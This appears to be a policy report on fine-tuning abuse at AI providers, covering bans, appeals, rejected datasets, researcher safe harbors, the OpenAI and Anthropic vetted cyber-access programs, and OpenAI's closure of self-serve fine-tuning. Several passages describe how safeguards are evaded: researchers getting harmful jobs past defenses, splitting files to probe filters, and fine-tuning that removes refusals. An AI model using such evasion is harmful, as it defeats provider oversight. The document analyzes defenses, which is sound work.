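The lack of publicly reported bans for fine-tuning abuse is weak evidence that such abuse is rare. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and its reports concentrate on crime, state-linked activity and influence campaigns. Even if someone covered in these reports had fine-tuned a model, OpenAI might have left that out to avoid giving others the idea.

A provider can also stop harmful fine-tuning without banning anyone, by automatically rejecting a file or blocking a model. These refusals would not normally appear in a threat report, and there could be thousands of them for every ban. Nobody outside the company can tell how many stopped an abuser and how many stopped someone like the customer with the $500 job.

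The checks could also be missing abuse. Researchers repeatedly got harmful jobs past OpenAI's defenses, so a criminal could presumably have done the same. But a criminal with some technical skill can fine-tune an openly available model without leaving any record at a provider, so it is plausible that few have tried to abuse hosted services.

The lack of public cases weakens any claim that bans deter fine-tuning abuse, because someone deciding whether to submit a harmful dataset has no example of a person who lost an account for doing so.

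### Mistakes in both directions

OpenAI uses several kinds of automated detection, including classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms or sources, and fingerprints of known files. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company then assesses the accounts and conversations that these systems flag.

Many suspicious requests are hard to judge. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI says that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. OpenAI therefore looks at patterns of behavior instead of isolated requests. This should protect people who ask one odd question, but a security researcher's requests can form much the same pattern as a malware developer's.

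OpenAI has acknowledged on X that a bug led it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, according to the undated article *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. OpenAI said it was restoring access and fixing related problems with subscriptions and credits, but did not say how many accounts were involved. Some users reported that the bug had broken products they built on the API, and that automated replies had rejected their appeals almost immediately. The bug was in account enforcement generally, and the article doesn't mention fine-tuning.

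Other disputed bans come from rules about who may use a service, as in the reports from Claude users with Russian passports.

A provider can also make the opposite mistake and restore a dangerous customer's account. In a California lawsuit, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot fed his delusions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports her allegation that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it in August 2025. She alleges that a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake and restored the account, although the chats named people he was targeting. According to the lawsuit, he was arrested the following January.

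OpenAI said it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation. The woman sued the next day. On April 13, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6. The order was temporary and did not decide whether her account of events was correct.

If the allegations are true, the human reviewer was wrong and the automated system was right to stop the account, even if "Mass Casualty Weapons" was the wrong label. Human review therefore doesn't guarantee fewer errors. A reviewer who checks only whether the label is accurate may miss a different danger in the same conversations. The same could happen with fine-tuning if a reviewer cleared a dataset of the violation a classifier had flagged without considering what else the finished model might do.

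### How OpenAI handles appeals

OpenAI lets customers appeal both warnings and deactivations, through a link in the notification email or an online form. Its help page on deactivated accounts asks for the user and organization IDs and any relevant context. OpenAI also asks for dates of suspected break-ins and details of unrecognized charges, so victims of stolen keys can explain what happened. It may temporarily suspend a hijacked account to protect its owner.

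The form is less suited to a dispute about fine-tuning because OpenAI doesn't ask for a job number or an explanation of the training data. The customer would have to include these as context. OpenAI promises to reply "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline. In its usage policy effective October 29, 2025, OpenAI says it will "work to make things right" if it has made a mistake.

Like the usage policy, the help pages give no figures on appeals. Even if they gave the share of appeals that succeed, that would not be the share of bans that were mistaken. Suppose a provider banned 1,000 accounts, 100 customers appealed and 40 won. The provider would have reversed 40% of the appealed bans, but only 4% of all bans. The true error rate could be higher, because some honest customers give up without appealing, or lower, if some abusers won their appeals. To measure it, a provider would have to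 review a random sample of all bans, including those not appealed, ideally with reviewers who didn't know the original decision.

### Disputes over rejected training data

Most public complaints from fine-tuning customers are about rejected jobs, not lost accounts. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic described trying to train GPT-4o mini to classify political debate, which sometimes included crude language. The academic wrote that OpenAI's support staff had suggested removing the problem examples, but that would have changed the dataset and made the results hard to compare with those of earlier models. The academic then tried a public dataset of political tweets that researchers use to test such classifiers, and OpenAI's system rejected that too.

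Other customers couldn't tell which examples to remove. One removed the 17 of 900 examples that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged and still got the same rejection. Another split a file into pieces and submitted each one to find the problem, which is also how an abuser would learn what passes. Someone whose dataset contained election campaign emails wrote to two OpenAI teams and had no reply from either after a month.

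In a thread about training models on images, a person who appears to be an OpenAI employee said the company had deliberately kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse and was working on more specific ones. The same person looked up one customer's job and pointed to the rejected images. The customer got this help because that person happened to read the thread.

That case also shows why customers' own figures for false positives are unreliable. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 said OpenAI had wrongly flagged almost 80% of a set of industrial photographs. The customer later realized that some of them accidentally included people's faces, which OpenAI did not allow in training images, so most of those flags may have been correct under the rule. Another customer in the thread put their own rate at about 100 images in 22,000, or 0.5%.

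OpenAI made exceptions for customers it trusted. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, the apparent employee mentioned a "trust tier" for partners, large and small, whose intended uses OpenAI had reviewed. Spending more was not enough to qualify. It is sensible to treat the same images differently depending on who wants to train on them, but customers outside the tier had no obvious way to make their case. In another thread, *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a customer building a therapy assistant complained that there seemed to be no appeal process for training data.

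Technical faults can be easier to resolve. After the fix announced in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, customers had to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs. Such a fix doesn't help customers whose harmless data actually resembles harmful data.

### Protection for safety researchers

Researchers who test safeguards are especially likely to look like abusers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. The one case it describes involved ordinary use rather than fine-tuning. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees,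 and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open new accounts.

The threat of suspension also affects which risks people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues and leaves out anyone who decided not to do the research, so it may understate the problem.

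*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes two commitments by AI companies. The first is a *legal safe harbor*, a promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting vulnerabilities. It would cover claims under the US laws on unauthorized computer access and on bypassing technical protections, both of which Microsoft used against Storm-2139. It could not protect researchers from criminal prosecution, because that protection would have to come from governments.

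Under a *technical safe harbor*, the company would also try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. One way to do this is to let universities or nonprofits approve researchers and give them API keys. The company could trace each key to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse.

Longpre and colleagues also sketch a version that relies on registration and appeals:

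1. Before starting, researchers register their names, institution, API key, topics and timetable, including any topics that the usage policy forbids.
2. If the company's systems flag an account, staff check whether it has registered. They can suspend it if it has not.
3. For a registered account, staff check whether the institution is recognized, whether the violations fit the plan, and whether the researcher has followed the reporting rules.
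4. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account and contact the institution. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a decision within about 30 days.

Abusers could pose as researchers, but Longpre and colleagues say protection would depend on what people do rather than what they call themselves. Anyone who broke the law, harmed others or failed to report a vulnerability would lose it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that others may weigh the risks differently and that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

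This answer is convincing for the legal commitment. An abuser with a false name has little fear of a lawsuit anyway, so a promise not to sue honest researchers gives the abuser almost nothing. The answer is less convincing for the technical commitment, at least for fine-tuning, because a person may have used a model without refusals for weeks before staff judge their conduct. Registration helps because an impostor would need a recognized institution to vouch for them, although someone with a stolen university key could still get through.

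Requiring an institutional affiliation would exclude some of the people the proposal is meant to help. Reid Southen, who took part in the Midjourney research, is the only one of the paper's 23 authors listed without one.

In January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and kept sole discretion over who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models as long as people reported any harmful output immediately. OpenAI later banned "unsolicited safety testing" without making clear whether research covered by the earlier protection counts as solicited.

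Neither of OpenAI's two phrases mentions fine-tuning, and Longpre and colleagues found the scope of both ambiguous. The proposal can clearly include fine-tuning, since it covers research into any flaw in a system and cites Qi and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service as an example of useful outside testing. Three of the researchers who developed that attack also signed the proposal.

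A technical safe harbor protects accounts from suspension. Even a full one would have done little for the academic with the political dataset, because an automated check had rejected the file and OpenAI had not suspended the account. Fine-tuning researchers would also need a way to get a particular job approved.

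## Approved customers and the end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, 2026

A provider can approve a fine-tuning job in advance by working on it with the customer. OpenAI has done this for a few organizations since late 2023, while thousands of others uploaded files to its self-serve service. In 2026 it began closing the self-serve service. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the models that were best at hacking to approved customers, but these customers get a ready-made model and can't train their own.

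### Custom models for a few partners

By April 2024, OpenAI's custom-model program had two levels. In the first, assisted fine-tuning, OpenAI's technical staff helped the customer prepare training data and tests, and could use settings and methods unavailable in the self-serve service. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company with more than 30 million subscribers, worked with OpenAI to adapt GPT-4 to customer service in Korean. Within weeks, the tuned model scored 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.6 for ordinary GPT-4.

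At the second level, OpenAI trains a model for a single customer and can change any step of the training. It did this for Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. That is 100,000 times as much text as in OpenAI's sample self-serve job. Lawyers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time.

OpenAI had met with dozens of customers to learn what they needed. Its announcement mentions no identity check and no safety criteria for choosing partners. But staff who spend weeks building a dataset with a customer learn more about what the data is for than they could from a form or an identity document. A customer who wanted to remove a model's refusals would have to hide that goal from the staff planning the training. No company will assign researchers to a job that costs twenty cents, so this approach doesn't scale to small jobs.

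OpenAI also began reinforcement fine-tuning with selected customers, in an invitation-only trial from December 2024. Five months later, it opened the method to organizations that had verified their identity, a check that most honest companies could pass.

Microsoft's private preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning was a similar step. In 2024 Anthropic offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, through Amazon's Bedrock platform. Little is publicly known about how Google and Amazon choose partners for custom models.

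### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

A refusal that stops a criminal can also stop a security team, because both may ask for the same thing. For example, a team may need code that attacks the unpatched program to check that a patch works. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its models refuse fewer requests from approved security workers. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

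OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in web software to show how three levels of access differ. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code to exploit the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code but refused to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, used the code to break into a test server.

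OpenAI makes these cyber models by fine-tuning its own general models to refuse less. It is deliberately doing, for one field, what an abuser might use hosted fine-tuning to do. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gave results from an internal test of how often models carry out advanced hacking requests:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
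| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards around the model lifted | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Lifting the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused. Further training removed nearly all of those refusals, so with GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI depends much more on choosing its users well and monitoring what they do.

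OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work and is open to individuals and organizations. An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key, a small device for signing in. A stolen password can't be used to sign in without it. The applicant then verifies their identity. OpenAI warns that completing these steps doesn't guarantee approval. It also considers the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

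Red gives access to the cyber models. Only organizations can apply, and they need separate approval and must pass stronger checks. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of these models, requires another approval, and OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from listed network addresses. Only a small number of customers had access when OpenAI released it in November, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set for a task, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

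Approval covers only named accounts and internal work on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. Administrators must turn on the extra access for particular staff or projects. Customers can't resell this access or build it into a product for outsiders, although OpenAI has a separate partner program for some outside work.

The contract on OpenAI's application page for organizations is stricter than its ordinary terms. A false or outdated answer on the form is a material breach, and OpenAI can end access without a refund. The customer must also cover third-party claims if someone misuses its approved credentials, and the usual cap on liability does not apply. This gives a real company a strong reason to control who has access, but does little to deter an applicant with a false identity and no assets.

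Honest applicants can still fail vetting. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that OpenAI had refused them individual access even though they had passed Persona's identity check, and that Anthropic had immediately approved them for its own program. The researcher suspected a bug and said OpenAI's support staff could not escalate the case.

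### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

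In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic looked for organizations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

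This criterion measures how much damage an attack on the applicant would cause. That is a sensible way to hand out a scarce defensive tool, but it doesn't measure how likely the applicant's staff are to misuse the tool. A power company could be an excellent choice for Glasswing and still have an employee who sells access.

Later that month Anthropic upgraded Glasswing members to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could therefore sell one model to everyone and reserve its riskier abilities for selected customers.

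On October 6, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a wider scheme, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The details are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which describes three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized simulated attacks, writing attack tools | Simulated attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
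| Applicants | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All applicants verify their identity and describe their security work, and Red Team applicants must also provide evidence. A large company must show that it has a serious security program, for example with a certificate from an outside auditor, and that its team is qualified, for example with professional certificates or published research. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

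A small testing firm can instead qualify if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. These requirements keep out newly created front companies. They are less of an obstacle to a state, which can set up a company a year in advance and staff it with real experts. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

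The program also restricts API keys because they can be stolen. Defense Access customers can use only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, they can't use API keys at all. On Anthropic's developer platform, customers in the two higher tiers must already turn API keys off. If an organization has more users than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number is back within the limit.

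By default, Anthropic keeps data from customers in the program and lets people review automated warnings, though some large customers are exempt. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support this human review, so only exempt customers can use the program there.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. This lets an honest firm add a document it forgot, but it also lets a dishonest one submit more convincing evidence, so the program depends on Anthropic comparing the two applications.

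### Ready-made models, not customer fine-tuning

Neither program's public terms mention fine-tuning by customers. Daybreak customers use models through ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and an API. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its existing models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the newest of these models, covers prices, a faster mode and data retention, but not fine-tuning by customers. A private agreement could allow it, but neither company has announced one.

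OpenAI trains GPT-5.6-Cyber itself, so it avoids the hardest problem with hosted fine-tuning, which is judging thousands of datasets and tuned models. It knows what is in the dataset and can test the finished model thoroughly before anyone uses it. It still has to judge the customers, but the two programs give little evidence of how well vetting would work if approved customers could train models themselves.

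Anthropic also serves customers it hasn't approved for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting someone prompt a model directly. A customer who receives only a security alert or suggested patch can't easily steer the model toward an attack. Anthropic therefore built Mythos 5 into a product that scans a customer's code and returns its findings.

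The same idea could help some fine-tuning customers, such as Ayala's organization, which needed violent text to train a classifier. A provider could accept such data if the tuned model were restricted to returning one of a few fixed labels, such as "violent" or "not violent". Even if the training removed its refusals, the model could not give anyone instructions for a crime. This would not work for customers who need a model to write free text, such as emails.

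### Google DeepMind's proposal for access review

In a 2025 paper on AI safety, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a form of review that would apply to fine-tuning itself. Customers would state their purpose, prove who they are, accept checks that their use matches that purpose, and face penalties if they try to evade the system.

For example, a security company might apply to train a malware detector. It would verify its identity and explain that the model will label programs as safe or dangerous. The provider's staff could then check that the training data contains labeled malware samples, not instructions for writing malware. After training, the provider would expect the company to ask the model to classify programs. If the company asked the model for new malicious code instead, its use would no longer match its stated purpose.

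A statement of purpose helps much more if someone later compares it with the customer's data and requests. OpenAI's early application reviews and Microsoft's registration form mostly lacked this comparison.

Penalties deal with people who try to stay just below a threshold. A provider could forbid splitting one dataset across several jobs or accounts to get past a check, much as banking rules forbid splitting payments. It could then act on the splitting without proving that each piece was harmful.

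A bank customer who splits payments to evade reporting rules can go to prison, but an AI provider can usually only close an abuser's account or sue. Both of the provider's penalties depend on the identity check, because they work on people who can't easily come back under another name.

Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program include versions of all four parts, but apply them to ordinary use. Both companies ask applicants about their purpose, check their identity, monitor use and can remove customers. OpenAI also treats false answers on an organization's application form as a breach of contract. Neither company has reported how many applicants it refused or how many approved customers it later removed.

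At OpenAI's early pace of about 800 models a day, spending an hour reviewing each fine-tuning job this way would take 100 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing each new customer once, also for an hour, would take about four people if 30 new organizations joined a day. A provider could combine the two by reviewing all new customers but only those jobs that don't seem to fit the customer's stated purpose.

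### OpenAI's withdrawal, by date

OpenAI took a different course and stopped accepting fine-tuning customers. On May 7, 2026, it notified developers that it was winding down its self-serve platform in three steps, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never run one |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
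| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Qi and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 Turbo for their ten-example attack.

The end of o4-mini probably ended self-serve reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model customers could still train with reinforcement fine-tuning, and that supervised fine-tuning was limited to the GPT-4.1 family. If so, the only OpenAI fine-tuning method known to require ID ended before the others did.

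OpenAI's timetable gives no reason for closing the service. Neither does the notice OpenAI added to its April 2024 fine-tuning announcement, or the part of its email to customers that appears in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum thread. OpenAI said it was retiring the older models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. That explanation also applies to some tuned versions, but it doesn't explain why customers can't train newer models.

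One developer guessed that OpenAI might want to save money, and another that it was short of computing power. It would also be a guess to say that OpenAI acted for safety. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected customers on the same day that it closed fine-tuning to new customers, but neither announcement connects the two decisions.

The rules for who could stay depended on whether an organization had trained a model and was still using it, not on what the model did, so they also don't look like vetting. An abuser who regularly used a harmful fine-tuned model in May and June would have met the July condition, while a safety researcher who ran one experiment in 2025 and then moved on would not have.

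Whatever the reason, the withdrawal will prevent some abuse. From January 7, nobody will be able to submit a harmful dataset to the self-serve service, even with a stolen key. Harmful models that customers have already trained could keep working after that date, so OpenAI will still need to monitor them.

### Where customers can still train models

Other companies still offer hosted fine-tuning. The table lists the main services discussed so far and the customer checks they are known to apply:

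| Service | Models | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Only existing, active customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI models, among others | An Azure account; registration for some restricted models |
| Google's Agent Platform | Gemini models | No approval specific to fine-tuning known |
| Amazon SageMaker | Amazon's Nova models | No approval specific to fine-tuning known |
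| Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker | Models with public weights | Accurate account details; no routine identity check known |

OpenAI's notices cover only its own platform, and Microsoft runs a separate fine-tuning service. A developer who missed OpenAI's cutoff may therefore still be able to fine-tune an OpenAI model through Azure, probably without having to state a purpose.

Fireworks AI also trains models for customers, though it restricted the service after its October breaches.

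These services do little vetting specific to fine-tuning customers. The most demanding checks of 2026, such as Anthropic's request for test reports and professional certificates, apply to people who use a finished model. Someone who wants to retrain a somewhat weaker model may need only an account and a payment method.

A reasonable explanation for this difference is that the strongest hacking models can do more damage than GPT-4.1, even with all of GPT-4.1's refusals removed. A provider with limited staff should therefore spend more staff time on customers for the more dangerous model. This argument gets weaker as the models open to fine-tuning improve, and it doesn't justify skipping easy checks, such as asking new customers for a statement of purpose.

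### Large firms, small firms and open weights

Selecting customers lets a provider offer abilities it would otherwise have to withhold from everyone. By early June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in software. Releasing the same model publicly without strong safeguards would have let criminals look for the same flaws. Selection also leaves the provider with few enough customers to monitor, each with a reputation to protect.

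Critics object that selective access gives AI companies too much power over who succeeds. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies compete partly on how quickly they find flaws, so one with access could build products that its rivals can't match. Axios also points out that selective access is good business, since AI companies can charge for dangerous abilities while keeping them from attackers.

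OpenAI made a similar criticism of hand-picking in April. It wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to use objective criteria and automate more of the process. It has largely done so for the lower tier, where an individual can apply with an ID and a security key. But seven months later it gave GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable cyber model, to a small number of organizations, each approved separately. OpenAI was apparently not ready to rely on automated identity checks alone for this model.

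Large firms have an advantage because they are more likely to have audited security, managed devices and staff who can complete the paperwork. Glasswing's emphasis on attacks that could affect 100 million people also favored them directly. Individuals can't apply for the top tiers of either program, however skilled they are.

The newer rules reduce this advantage somewhat. Independent researchers can get Defense Access, small testing firms have their own route to Red Team Access, and Anthropic is giving $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber tools, and Glasswing had about 200 members in June, at most one in a thousand of that number.

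A second objection is that selecting customers only moves abusers elsewhere. Someone OpenAI or Anthropic turns down can still fine-tune a model with public weights on their own hardware. This often works just as well for removing refusals, because an abuser doesn't need the best model to write threats or scam messages.

Selecting customers can still delay access to abilities that public models lack. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The 6-to-12-month window began this week and runs until June 2027.

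A delay is especially valuable in cybersecurity because defenders can use the time to fix flaws, and a flaw that everyone has patched stays fixed when attackers get better models. Anthropic says that checking and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, so some of this time may go to waste. Other kinds of fine-tuning abuse, such as harassment or fraud, have no equivalent of a patch, so keeping a model from harassers protects people only until a similar model is free to download.
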